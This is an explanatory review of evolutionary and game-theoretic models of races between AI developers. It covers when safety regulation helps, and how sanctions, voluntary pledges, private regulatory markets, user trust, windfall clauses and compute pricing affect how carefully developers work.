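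More conditions must hold for sharing capability findings to reduce the danger. A leader can offer them in exchange for a laggard's restraint if the laggard is close enough to be a threat but not close enough to expect to win, and if the findings don't lead to the technology the laggard has renounced. Laboratories that publish everything can remove their reason to race each other, but only if none of them holds back its best work and no outside rival uses the published work to catch up. Partial openness, with late releases and secret projects, provides neither the conditional threat of such a pact nor the common frontier of full publication. The models therefore give little reason to expect the present mixture of publication and secrecy to slow anyone down.

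## When does a race need regulation, according to evolutionary models?

A rule that makes developers take more care is worthwhile only if they would otherwise take too little. In *To regulate or not* (preprint 2019, journal article 2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts use an evolutionary game model to work out when that happens. For a race that ends soon, they find that a safety rule does harm if cutting corners is only slightly risky, helps if it is moderately risky, and makes no difference if it is very risky. The finding of harm depends on assuming that speed is highly valuable and on counting only the developers' own gains and losses.

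### Copying whoever earns more

In an evolutionary model, competitors copy successful strategies instead of calculating the best response to their rivals. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the approach in 1973 to explain contests between animals, according to *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023). In biology, strategies spread because successful animals have more offspring. The same mathematics can describe how strategies spread among companies or countries through imitation.

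Imagine 100 developers, each with a fixed strategy, such as always cutting corners. They race each other in pairs, and from time to time a developer with an average payoff of f compares itself with another whose average payoff is g. It adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(g − f))).

Here β measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. At β = 0, a developer has a 50% chance of copying another, whatever the two earn. At β = 0.1, it has an 88% chance of copying a developer that earns 20 more, and a 12% chance of copying one that earns 20 less.

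Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts assume this happens so rarely that each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. They use the chance that each strategy replaces each of the others to calculate the share of time the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

When two strategies compete in a large population, the risk-dominant one has the larger long-run share. A strategy is risk-dominant if it earns more on average than the other against opponents who are equally likely to use either. In a stag hunt where a shared deer brings each hunter 3, a hare brings 2, and hunting deer alone brings nothing, hunting deer earns 1.5 on average against such opponents and hunting hare earns 2. Hunting hare is therefore risk-dominant and tends to spread by imitation, although everyone would be better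 off if they all hunted deer.

### A race for one large prize

In *To regulate or not*, two developers race to complete W steps and win a prize B, which stands for supremacy in a field of AI. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays a safety cost c. An unsafe developer doesn't pay this cost and completes s > 1 steps per round, so it finishes after W/s rounds. Each round, the two also split an income b from their existing products in proportion to their speeds.

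Cutting corners carries two risks. With probability p, a developer that is unsafe in every round suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. The probability is proportionally lower for a developer that is unsafe in only some rounds, and the setback harms only the unsafe developer. In each round, someone may also discover the unsafe work, and the developer then earns nothing from its products in that round.

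Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

A race is short when the prize B, spread over its W rounds, is worth much more than the income b from products. In the main example, W is 100, B is 10,000, b is 4 and c is 1. Here b and c hardly matter, so the average payoffs per round are simple.

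1. Two safe developers finish together and split the prize, so each earns B/2W per round.
2. Two unsafe developers also split the prize, but they finish in fewer rounds and may lose it. Each earns (1 − p)sB/2W.
3. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids a setback. It earns (1 − p)sB/W, and its rival earns nothing.

Developers as a group do better when all are safe than when all are unsafe if B/2W is larger than (1 − p)sB/2W, which requires p to exceed 1 − 1/s. Imitation spreads safety only if safety is risk-dominant, meaning that a safe developer's payoffs against a safe rival and an unsafe one, B/2W and 0, add up to more than an unsafe developer's, (1 − p)sB/W and (1 − p)sB/2W. This requires p to exceed 1 − 1/(3s).

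If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. The table shows each developer's payoff per round in the main example, ignoring the small amounts.

| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Strategy that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | Unsafe |
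| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Safe |

At 60%, the race is a Prisoners' Dilemma. With β = 0.1, a single unsafe developer has about a 65% chance of taking over a population of 100 safe ones, while a single safe developer has practically no chance of taking over a population of unsafe ones.

At a risk of 70%, the race is a stag hunt. A developer earns more by being safe if its rival is certain to be safe, so developers who calculate their payoffs and trust each other could stay safe. Safety is harder to sustain among developers who imitate others, because safe developers earn more than unsafe ones only while they make up more than 82% of the population. Once chance reduces their share below that, imitation tends to eliminate them. This threshold falls as the risk rises and reaches 50% at a risk of 78%, where safety becomes risk-dominant.

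Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race. A developer that starts out safe against an unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, so the rival wins the whole prize.

The three strategies also leave out an obvious way to cheat. Fernández Domingos and Han add a fourth, which starts unsafe and then copies its rival. Against a developer that is always safe, it cuts corners only once. If the lead from that round decides the race, it wins with almost no risk of a setback, however dangerous cutting corners in every round would be. A population of developers that are always safe would therefore be easier to exploit than it appears with only the original three strategies.

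### Three zones

The thresholds divide short races into three zones. When p is above 1 − 1/(3s), the race is in the compliance zone, where developers become safe without being told to. When p is between the two thresholds, the race is in the dilemma zone, where developers would all gain from safety but imitation makes them unsafe. When p is below 1 − 1/s, the race is in the innovation zone, where imitation also makes developers unsafe, but they earn more than they would by being safe.

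At a risk of 60%, a rule that made every developer act safely would therefore raise each one's payoff from 30 to 50. At 20%, it would lower the payoff from 60 to 50, and at 90% it would make hardly any difference. Later work on fines, rewards and voluntary pledges, including *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), starts from the same zones.

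The paper advises regulators to find out which zone a race is in before they act. Its argument against regulating every race alike is sound within the model. But the innovation zone is so large that, with s = 1.5, it includes races in which developers who cut corners have a 30% chance of losing everything they have earned.

### What finishing sooner is worth

The innovation zone is so large because the model divides each payoff by the number of rounds the race takes. Two unsafe developers finish in two-thirds of the time, so the same prize is worth 1.5 times as much to them in the model. Dividing by time is reasonable for a company that can start another race of equal value as soon as one ends, as it might with a series of similar products. It fits badly with a race for lasting supremacy, which a developer needs to win only once.

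If the prize is available once and its date doesn't matter, two safe developers get B/2 each and two unsafe ones get (1 − p)B/2 each. Developers are then better off if both are safe, at any level of risk. But safe development still spreads by imitation only when p is above two-thirds, so the innovation zone disappears and the dilemma zone runs from zero to two-thirds.

Developers usually want a prize sooner, so a race for a single prize falls somewhere between these cases. Suppose a safe race takes three years, an unsafe one takes two, and developers discount the future at 10% a year. The innovation zone then ends at a risk of 9.5% instead of 33%, and the dilemma zone extends from there to 70%. Regulation can still do harm, but only at much lower levels of risk.

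### When the prize is far away

In a very long race, the prize adds almost nothing to the average payoff per round, so developers care mainly about selling their current products. With b = 4, c = 1 and no chance of detection, two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p) each. Both are therefore better off if both are safe when p is above 2c/b, which is 50% here.

Speed no longer affects this threshold, because the two developers divide the same income however fast they work. Speed still matters when a safe developer competes with an unsafe one, because the faster developer sells more. The following thresholds come from the paper's formulas with s = 1.5.

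| Chance of detection per round | Safety is collectively better above | Always safe beats always unsafe above | Conditionally safe beats always unsafe above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 25% |
| 25% | 47% | 40% | 23% |
| 50% | 33% | Any risk | 17% |

Conditional safety does much better here than in a short race, because losing the first of a million rounds barely reduces a developer's total payoff. The table also shows the opposite dilemma. Without detection, at risks between 25% and 50%, conditionally safe developers take over from unsafe ones even though everyone would earn more by being unsafe. The paper concludes that governments may need to encourage risk-taking in such races.

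Part of this result comes from an inconsistency in the payoffs. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe rival is itself unsafe from the second round on, so under the model's rules it should face nearly the full setback risk. The published payoff table leaves that risk out. With the risk included, conditional safety beats constant corner-cutting only when safety is also collectively better, whatever the chance of detection. The remaining excess caution comes from detection, which can make unsafe work unprofitable even when the setback risk is low. For example, with a 50% chance of detection, developers that are always safe win at any setback risk. But when that risk is below 33%, developers would earn more if they were all unsafe.

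In a very long race, developers gain from being unsafe only by saving the cost of safety, so "innovation" is a misleading name for that gain. At a setback risk of 30% and with no detection, each of two unsafe developers saves 1 per round and loses 0.6 on average through setbacks. The case for encouraging unsafe development is that precautions cost developers more than the setbacks they prevent, but whether society should want it depends on who else the setbacks harm.

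In another version of the model, a developer caught cutting corners loses its income for many later rounds. This penalty makes no difference in a short race, where that income is negligible compared with the prize. In a very long race, if the penalty lasts for a substantial part of it, the effect is the same as certain detection in every round. Unsafe developers then earn nothing, so safety wins out at any level of risk.

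### More developers

The paper's supplement extends the race to N developers. In a short race, the point at which safety is collectively better stays at 1 − 1/s, but imitation now spreads safety only if p exceeds

1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

A safe developer gets a share of the prize only if every one of its rivals is safe too. An unsafe developer gets a share unless it suffers a setback, and its share is larger when fewer of its rivals are unsafe. With s = 1.5, the dilemma zone ends at a risk of 78% for two developers, 88% for three, 94% for five and 98% for ten. As in the original model, a race is usually more dangerous with more developers, but for a different reason, which is that a single unsafe developer is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize.

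In long races, adding developers raises the level of risk up to which the model counts unsafe development as collectively better. The developers divide a fixed income, but each pays its own safety cost, so the total cost of safety rises with their number while the income stays the same. With b = 6, c = 1 and no detection, the threshold is a risk of 33% with two developers and 83% with five. A regulator shouldn't take this as a reason to relax safety rules in a crowded market, because a higher combined safety bill for the companies doesn't reduce customers' need for protection from products that might fail.

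### Who loses from a setback

In the main model, a setback harms only the racer who suffers it. A variant tests how much this matters by letting the setback also destroy some or all of the safe rival's payoff. In a short race, neither threshold changes, and the paper describes its results as robust to whether setbacks are individual or collective.

This test is weaker than it seems, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so in a short race it has almost nothing left for a shared setback to destroy. In a long race it still has income to lose, so sharing the setback removes part of its advantage over unsafe developers. With the numbers used above and no detection, a fully shared setback raises the risk needed for constant safety to win from 64% to 74%, and the risk needed for conditional safety to win from 25% to 50%.

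The setback in the main model isn't entirely private. If an unsafe developer finishes first and then suffers a setback, its safe rival doesn't inherit the prize, so neither developer gets it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which uses the same race, likewise relates the risk to the precautions the winning team omitted.

A truly private failure would knock the unsafe developer out of the race and leave the prize to a survivor. If setbacks work this way and hit unsafe developers independently, the payoffs change as follows.

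- A safe developer that meets an unsafe one now wins the prize with probability p, and earns pB/W on average.
- Two unsafe developers earn (1 − p²)sB/2W each, because one can take the whole prize if the other fails.

With s = 1.5, safety becomes collectively better at a risk of 58% and imitation favours it from 59%, so the dilemma almost vanishes. With a smaller speed advantage, s = 1.1, the dilemma zone runs from 30% to 49%, compared with 9% to 70% in the published model. When a careless competitor's failure clears the way for a careful one, patience becomes a good strategy and developers have less need of a regulator. The published zones better fit dangers that ruin the opportunity for everybody, such as an accident that makes the public reject the technology.

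### When outsiders bear the disaster

None of these versions includes anyone outside the race. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) defend the emphasis on individual risk. They suggest that many of the most severe AI risks may fall first and most directly on developers and their immediate users, whereas everyone shares the damage from climate change, and owners of nuclear weapons are less exposed to accidents with their own arsenals.

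That may be right about who suffers first, but the case for regulation depends on the total harm, and users don't decide how carefully a system is built. Fernández Domingos and Han, whose experiment uses the same kind of private risk, acknowledge that many real safety failures also harm other actors or society.

Extending the short race to include harm to outsiders widens the range of risks for which safety would benefit society but doesn't spread by imitation. Suppose that when both developers are unsafe, the race ends in disaster with probability p. The disaster destroys the whole value of success, including benefits to users, and also harms outsiders by h times that value. Safety is then better for society when p exceeds (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). The developers' own payoffs haven't changed, so imitation still spreads safety only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s).

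| Harm to outsiders, relative to the value of success | Dilemma zone with s = 1.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 33% to 78% |
| Equal | 17% to 78% |
| 9 times | 3.3% to 78% |
| 99 times | 0.33% to 78% |

These figures are still based on the model's generous treatment of speed. If, as in the earlier example, a safe race takes three years and society discounts the future at 10% a year, a harm nine times the value of success reduces the lower limit to about 1%.

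The claim that regulation can do harm therefore applies mainly to failures that do little damage to anyone except the developer. An unreliable chess program might belong in the innovation zone. An undertested self-driving car endangers other road users, and the developer's willingness to accept that risk is little reason for them to accept it. If a disaster could kill large numbers of people, the race would fall outside the innovation zone at almost any plausible level of risk.

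In the evolutionary model in *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), unsafe AI harms only its users, not the developer. A developer gains b from each user who adopts its system, pays c if it makes the system safe, and pays a penalty v if it doesn't. If users adopt without checking, a safe developer earns b − c and an unsafe one earns b − v, so developers make their systems safe only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

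Users who check can discipline developers too, because they abandon an unsafe system after one bad experience. Suppose b is 4, c is 1, there is no penalty, and each user deals with the same developer for ten rounds. A safe developer earns 3 per round, while an unsafe one earns 4 in the first round and then loses its customer, averaging 0.4 per round. But checking takes time or money, so once most developers are safe, users who don't check do slightly better than those who do. More users then stop checking, which makes cutting corners profitable again.

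Bashir and colleagues find three lasting outcomes: users reject unsafe AI, widely adopt unsafe AI, or widely adopt safe AI. The third arises when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to do it at least occasionally. This model has no equivalent of the compliance zone, in which fear of a setback is enough to keep developers careful. When others bear the harm, developers need an outside incentive to be safe.

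In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), regulators are also players, and may neglect their work if it doesn't pay. Some trustworthy development appears if governments reward regulators for doing a good job and the AI is not too risky to use. It also appears if users can see how well regulators have performed and base their trust on that, provided enforcing the rules isn't too expensive.

### Acting before the risk is known

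A regulator following the advice in *To regulate or not* would need to know how long the race will last, how much speed developers gain by cutting corners, and how likely a setback is. The paper argues that a rough idea of the timescale is enough, since it matters only whether the race is short or long. Even that can be hard to judge. In 2023, Han thought an AI able to do everything humans do would probably take very long to build, whereas the takeoff in Gan's main scenario lasts only 18 months.

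Han also concedes that data on the risks and gains are usually missing early in a technology's development. Like the risk-neutral states considered earlier, a regulator can still act on its average estimate of p, by comparing it with the collective threshold. If it thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 70%, the average is 40%. Two unsafe developers would then earn 45 each on average, compared with 50 if both were safe, so a safety rule would be worthwhile despite a 50% chance that the race is in the innovation zone. Any harm to outsiders lowers the threshold and strengthens the case for regulation.

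Developers have a harder time learning the risk than the method implies. The model uses average payoffs that already include setbacks, as if the population had been through enough races to see how often unsafe development causes them. If the true risk is 5% per race, there is a 60% chance that ten unsafe races in a row will end without a setback. During such a run, developers looking for a strategy to copy would see only that unsafe developers were earning more.

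## Which rules and incentives make the modelled races safer?

A government that wants a safer race can punish careless developers, reward careful ones, pay inspectors, or change what developers gain by winning. In the models, sanctions are the strongest option, but they also deter developers from taking profitable risks. Pledges backed by sanctions avoid that problem, though they do little for outsiders. Inspection works only if inspectors still earn something when there are no careless developers left to catch.

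Several of these models build on the short race in *To regulate or not*. The examples below use its main numbers, in which unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. With these numbers, two safe developers earn 50 each per round, while two unsafe ones earn 75 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback. The dilemma zone covers setback risks from 33% to 78%.

### Slowing careless developers and speeding up careful ones

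In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, developers can punish each other for unsafe work. A punisher always works safely. If its rival was unsafe in the previous round, the punisher slows the rival down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate with it. The punisher also loses some speed.

Suppose punishing slows the punisher by 0.3 steps per round and its rival by a full step. The punisher then advances by 0.7 steps per round and the unsafe rival by 0.5, so the punisher wins after about 142 rounds and earns 70 per round. Its earnings against a safe rival and an unsafe one add up to 120, while an unsafe developer's add up to 75 at most. Punishers therefore tend to replace unsafe developers at any level of risk, even zero. This is useful in the dilemma zone, but in the innovation zone, where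 developers earn more by being unsafe, it lowers their payoffs, which the paper calls over-regulation.

Sanctions can work even if they slow the punisher and the unsafe developer equally. If each loses 0.75 steps per round, the unsafe developer still wins but takes about twice as long, so the prize is worth about half as much per round. Imitation then favours punishers over unsafe developers when the risk is above 67%, instead of 78%. If each loses 1.5 steps or more, the race stops, nobody gets the prize, and the threshold falls to 33%.

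The intermediate result depends on the model dividing every payoff by time. If the prize were worth the same whenever it arrived, a sanction that left the unsafe developer in front would change nothing. In a race towards lasting supremacy, a sanction therefore works only if it changes who wins or stops the race.

Safety enforced by punishment also tends not to last. Once every developer is safe, those who would punish the unsafe earn the same as those who wouldn't, so the number of punishers can drift down until unsafe developers return.

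This problem is worse with rewards. A rewarder gives up some of its own speed to make a safe rival faster, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. In one of the paper's examples, giving a reward slows the rewarder by 1.5 steps per round and speeds up the recipient by 3, so two rewarders advance by 2.5 steps each. Rewarders can displace unsafe developers when the risk is above 44%. But a safe developer that accepts rewards and gives none advances by 4 steps, while the rewarder goes backwards. Rewarders soon disappear, and unsafe developers can again exploit the safe ones that remain.

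In the simulations, rewards reduce unsafe development more than sanctions do only when rewards are costly to give but add much more speed than they cost. Unlike sanctions, though, rewards do not suppress risk-taking in the innovation zone, so the paper recommends rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is known to be high. This advice is based only on developers' earnings. If a disaster would also harm outsiders, the innovation zone is smaller, so sanctions would suppress useful risk-taking in fewer cases.

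### Punishing only broken promises

A regulator could avoid over-regulation by letting developers choose whether to be bound. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add a step before the race in which two developers may promise each other to work safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and only a developer that breaks it can be punished. There are five strategies:

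- a punishing pledger, which promises, keeps its word and punishes a partner that cheats;
- a passive pledger, which keeps its word but leaves punishment to others;
- a liar, which promises and then works unsafely;
- an open risk-taker, which makes no promise and works unsafely;
- an independent safe developer, which makes no promise but works safely anyway.

Teams that pledge to work safely do so only when their rival has also pledged. If the rival refuses, they cut corners too, so a team that openly takes risks can no longer win the whole prize against a careful competitor.

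1. Two pledgers earn 50 each per round.
2. A pledger and an open risk-taker both work unsafely, so each earns 75(1 − p), where p is the risk of a setback.
3. Two open risk-takers also earn 75(1 − p) each.
4. Pledging therefore spreads at the expense of open risk-taking when 50 is greater than 75(1 − p), which means at a risk above 33%.

This is exactly the point where developers are better off being safe. The regulator does not need to know the risk, because developers promise mutual safety if and only if they would gain from it.

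Punishment is still necessary to deal with liars. If it slows the punisher by 0.3 steps and the liar by 1, the honest developer wins. If it slows each of them by a full step, the punisher stops moving, and lying beats honest pledging at risks below about 60%. Han and colleagues also find liars in their simulations when punishment is inefficient. They suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation or having an institution impose the sanction. An institution isn't in the race, so punishing doesn't slow it down, and developers are no longer tempted to leave punishment to others. The White House Accord, by contrast, is a pledge with no penalty for breaking it.

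The pledges follow the developers' interests, which is a serious limitation when others bear the harm. If a disaster would harm outsiders nine times as much as success is worth, society would want developers to work safely whenever the risk is above 3.3%, but developers would not pledge to do so below 33%. Between those levels, the pledge system would protect their freedom to endanger other people. The retaliation that makes pledges work also means that a pledger cuts corners even against an independent developer that is working safely.

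### Influential developers

In the models so far, every developer is equally likely to race against every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, developers compete with and copy only their neighbours in a network. A regular grid, in which every developer has the same number of neighbours, hardly changes the results. A scale-free network, in which a few hubs have many connections and most developers have few, makes unsafe development much rarer in short races.

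A simple calculation suggests why. At a risk of 60%, an unsafe hub with 50 safe neighbours earns 3,000 per round, but this falls to 1,500 as its neighbours copy it. A safe hub's earnings rise to 2,500 as its neighbours copy it.

A regulator could therefore concentrate on the best-connected developers. In a short modelled race in the dilemma zone, making them permanently safe sharply raises safety across the network. Making moderately connected developers safe as well helps less. In the innovation zone, the same policy reduces risk-taking more gradually, so misjudging the risk does less harm.

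In a very long race, a single hub that always develops safely is usually enough to make all 1,000 developers safe. This is desirable when the risk is high, but it also happens when developers would earn more by taking risks. Without such a hub, some development in a scale-free network can remain unsafe in long races even when developers would be better off safe.

The benefit of the network disappears if the researchers divide each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours. Hubs matter because they race many times and other developers copy whoever earns the most in total, rather than the most per race. The result is also hard to apply to the few laboratories at the frontier, which all compete with each other and so are more like the fully connected population, where this effect does not arise.

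### Paying inspectors to find nothing

All these schemes require somebody to notice unsafe work. Under a proposal called regulatory markets, a government sets safety targets and requires AI companies to hire licensed private regulators, who compete to find better ways of checking the companies. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) ask how the government should pay these regulators.

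A lax regulator detects no unsafe companies. A thorough one spends 1 more, detects 60% of them, and slows those it catches to half the speed of a safe company. Companies see how thorough their regulator is before deciding how to behave. The government can pay a bounty for each unsafe company caught, or it can make what the paper calls a vigilant payment, which every regulator receives but must return if it missed a violation. The table gives a regulator's profit when either payment is 1.2.

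| Companies' conduct | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the last row, companies respond to inspection. If a regulator paid by bounty inspects thoroughly, they become safe, so it catches nobody and makes a loss. A bounty of 1.2 is too small to cover the cost of inspection even if every company is unsafe. Raising it above 1.67 would not solve the problem, because thorough inspection would be profitable only while companies were unsafe.

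With vigilant payments, a thorough regulator earns 0.2 in this situation and a lax one earns nothing. The payment has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough, which is 1 here. If lax regulators caught half of the unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

Vigilant payments also have weaknesses. When companies are safe whatever the regulator does, lax regulators earn more than thorough ones, so regulators grow complacent and unsafe conduct can return. If companies are unsafe regardless, thorough regulators lose money. Bova and colleagues see some merit in this, because regulators then give up where they can't change behaviour, which in the model happens mostly where the risk is low. A government that inspected companies itself with the same detection rate would remove the dilemma zone, but it would also keep punishing companies in the innovation zone.

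The value of that advantage depends on what counts as over-regulation. As an illustration, the authors suppose that large language models carry a disaster risk of around 50% and that skipping precautions makes companies four times as fast. The innovation zone then extends to a risk of 75%, so a regulatory market would mostly over-regulate. Few people outside the industry would call regulation excessive when the chance of disaster is 50%. The authors accept that over-regulation matters little if the harm to society is large enough, and the case for preferring private regulators to direct inspection then weakens too.

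The scheme also needs a government that can discover violations private regulators missed, which it always does in the model. If it discovered them only with probability q, a lax regulator would keep its payment the rest of the time, so the payment would have to exceed 1/q times the cost of a proper inspection to make thoroughness worthwhile. If the government found one missed violation in ten, it would have to pay more than ten times that cost. Bova and colleagues therefore want regulatory markets to complement public monitoring rather than replace it. They also warn of collusion, since companies may pay more for a regulator they expect to be lenient.

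### Users who judge the regulator

*Trust AI Regulation?* examines a source of discipline outside the government. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. In the main example, safety costs a developer 0.5 and the fine for being caught is 1.5. Developers therefore comply only if the share of users who adopt, multiplied by the share of regulators who enforce, exceeds one-third.

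Regulators receive a payoff of 4 whenever a user adopts a system, for example from a tax on sales. If users can't tell good regulators from bad ones, both receive this money, so enforcement only adds costs. Regulators then stop enforcing, however large the fine for developers, and safe development disappears.

A government reward for catching unsafe developers helps only partly, for the same reason that bounties fail in a regulatory market. Suppose enforcement costs 0.5 and catching a violator brings a net reward of 1.5. If all users adopt, regulators gain from enforcement only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Regulators therefore enforce when violations are common, developers respond by complying, rewards become rare, and enforcement lapses until violations return. Even this cycle arises only if users get some benefit from an unsafe system. If unsafe systems harm them on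 balance, adoption collapses in the simulations.

Users can break the cycle by refusing any system whose regulator has a poor record. A lax regulator then loses its income of 4. When all developers are safe and enforcement costs 0.5, the regulator still gains by enforcing if more than one user in eight follows this rule. This has the same effect as a vigilant payment, except that users, rather than the government, withdraw the money.

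Users' selective trust stops working as an incentive when oversight is expensive. If enforcement costs 5, a regulator that keeps the confidence of every user still loses 1. Regulators then need a large reward for catching violators, which again depends on there being violators to catch. Selective users can even make themselves worse off if they refuse an unsafe system that would still have been useful to them, because they lose that benefit and get no effective regulation in return. The paper mentions the high cost of evaluating frontier models and suggests that governments build up their own testing capacity or subsidize capable evaluators.

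Users also have to learn which regulators are effective. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) extends the model with commentators who can investigate either developers or regulators. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), bad publicity replaces official penalties. It can make developers act safely, unless the reporting is unreliable or it costs too much to follow the news or build safe systems. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play the game between users, developers and regulators.

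### Sharing the winner's gains

A windfall clause makes winning less important, so developers have less reason to cut corners. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova and colleagues add such a clause to the original model. Before the race, companies can sign an agreement that the winner will give a share t of its prize to good causes, which takes effect only if every company signs. The variable w is how bad a company finds giving the prize away, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

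The clause lowers the winner's payoff to 1 − tw and narrows the gap between winning and losing from e to e(1 − t). Only the ratio of the two affects the companies' choices, so they behave as if their enmity were

e(1 − t) / (1 − tw).

The table applies this to two companies when enmity is 0.5, the capability range is 2, w is 0.4 and information is public. The payoff is each company's average before it knows how capable it is.

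| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 23% | 0.578 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 15% | 0.575 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 4% | 0.591 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.600 |

Giving away the whole prize makes both companies better off than having no clause, because a safe race is worth more to them than the prize, but giving away half makes them slightly worse off than having no clause. Negotiators who compromised on a modest pledge could therefore find it harder to get signatures than if they had asked for the whole prize.

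Companies have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. With two companies, a full pledge is worthwhile if w is at most 0.42. With five, the limit rises to 0.67. This is above their enmity of 0.5, so they would sign even if they would rather see a rival win than give the prize away.

Bova and colleagues also conclude that companies would seldom want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities, because some clause would usually still suit them. But that clause would often differ from the one they had signed. In the example, a leader more than 0.3 ahead would be better off with no clause than with a full pledge, and leads of that size occur in 72% of races. A leader between 0.3 and 0.5 ahead would still accept a smaller pledge that made the race completely safe, and one further ahead would take every precaution anyway. Withdrawal would therefore cost good causes a great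 deal of money, but would make a disaster more likely only if the companies failed to renegotiate.

Collecting what was pledged after the race is the harder problem, because a company that had built transformative AI might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. If its rivals expected this, the pledge would not make them more careful during the race.

### Making a disaster costlier for whoever causes it

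Tan considers both sharing the prize and its counterpart, private liability. The shared loss D cancels out of a state's decision to deploy first, but a penalty that falls only on the responsible state does not. In the earlier example with D = 10, an additional penalty of 10 would raise the preemption threshold from 1.6 to 7.4, so a state would deploy first only if the technology was valuable enough to justify the original risk. The penalty brings the responsible state's total loss to 2D, the level at which Tan finds that the "suicide region" disappears.

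Tan acknowledges that nobody could enforce liability after an existential disaster, but argues that it would still deter. This is doubtful, because a state that expects never to pay has no reason to take a penalty into account. Developers would therefore need to put up the money in advance, as a bond or through insurance, though no bond could match the cost of human extinction. Tan also considers verification of AGI research, which slows the race during development but destabilises its final stage, when one side may try to break out.

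*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary fund, financed from the surplus the race creates, to speed up safety research. In Tan's example with an AGI worth 5, research would have to be about a third faster for deployment to have a positive expected payoff after five years. The states would still race, but the chance of success would be 73% instead of 63%.

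### Changing the price of computing power

A government can also influence developers through prices. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, it can make computing power cheaper or more expensive but can't dictate how developers divide it between performance and safety, so a subsidy meant for safety may speed up the race.

Whether dearer computing power makes a race safer depends on three quantities. α measures how quickly safety improves with the computing power spent on it, and β does the same for performance. θ measures how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as its performance rises. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

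2^(α − θβ).

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 4 to 1, an 80% chance of safety. If θ is 2, doubling the computing power lowers the chance to 74%. If θ is 0.5, it raises the chance to 83%. For identical developers, a higher price for computing power makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. If θ is smaller, a tax on computing power would make a disaster more likely. Nobody has reliable estimates of θ for frontier systems.

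A modest subsidy for a single developer can be dangerous because it may only intensify the contest, but a very large one can help by putting that developer so far ahead that its rivals can't compete. The developer can then be almost completely safe and still win. This holds only if it values performance purely as a means of winning. If it also wanted more capable systems for their own sake, it would use some of its advantage to improve performance instead of safety.

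If two developers disagree about how bad a disaster would be, subsidizing the less worried one is often safer. The more worried developer stays fairly careful even when its rival gains an advantage, while the less worried one has less reason to cut corners once it is ahead. The earlier finding in favour of subsidizing a developer that thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, and it fails if every developer can. Jensen and colleagues reached these results by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, so there may be exceptions that they did not test.

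In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), customers create some of the pressure for safety. Companies that build products on a provider's model bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for access to a safer one. Competition between these companies generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. Audits and fines increase that investment without public money, but they make adopting the model less profitable and may slow its spread. Subsidies increase both safety and profits at the government's expense.

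### What each instrument requires

| Instrument | What must the regulator know about the risk? | What must somebody detect? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on all unsafe work | Whether it is high enough to justify safety | Unsafe work by any developer |
| Rewards for safe work | Little | Which developers are safe |
| Sanctions on broken pledges | Nothing | Unsafe work by those who pledged |
| Vigilant payments | Roughly how much detection is desirable | Violations that private regulators missed |
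| Selective users | Nothing, but users must know if unsafe systems harm them | Which regulators are lax |
| Windfall clause | Nothing | Whether the winner has paid |
| Price of computing power | How much harder safety becomes as performance rises | Nothing |

Pledges and windfall clauses don't require a regulator to know the risk, because they leave that judgment to developers, who are likely to know more but consider only their own losses. This works well when a product mainly endangers the company that makes it. If a disaster would strike everyone, a regulator needs less precise knowledge, because even a small risk justifies precautions. The main difficulty is then detection, on which sanctions, pledges and inspection all depend.

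A windfall clause avoids that difficulty because nobody has to observe how carefully developers work. It could therefore complement inspection in a race where violations are hard to see, provided the companies believe the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues similarly suggest adding voluntary pledges to a regulatory market to keep the government's payments to regulators low.

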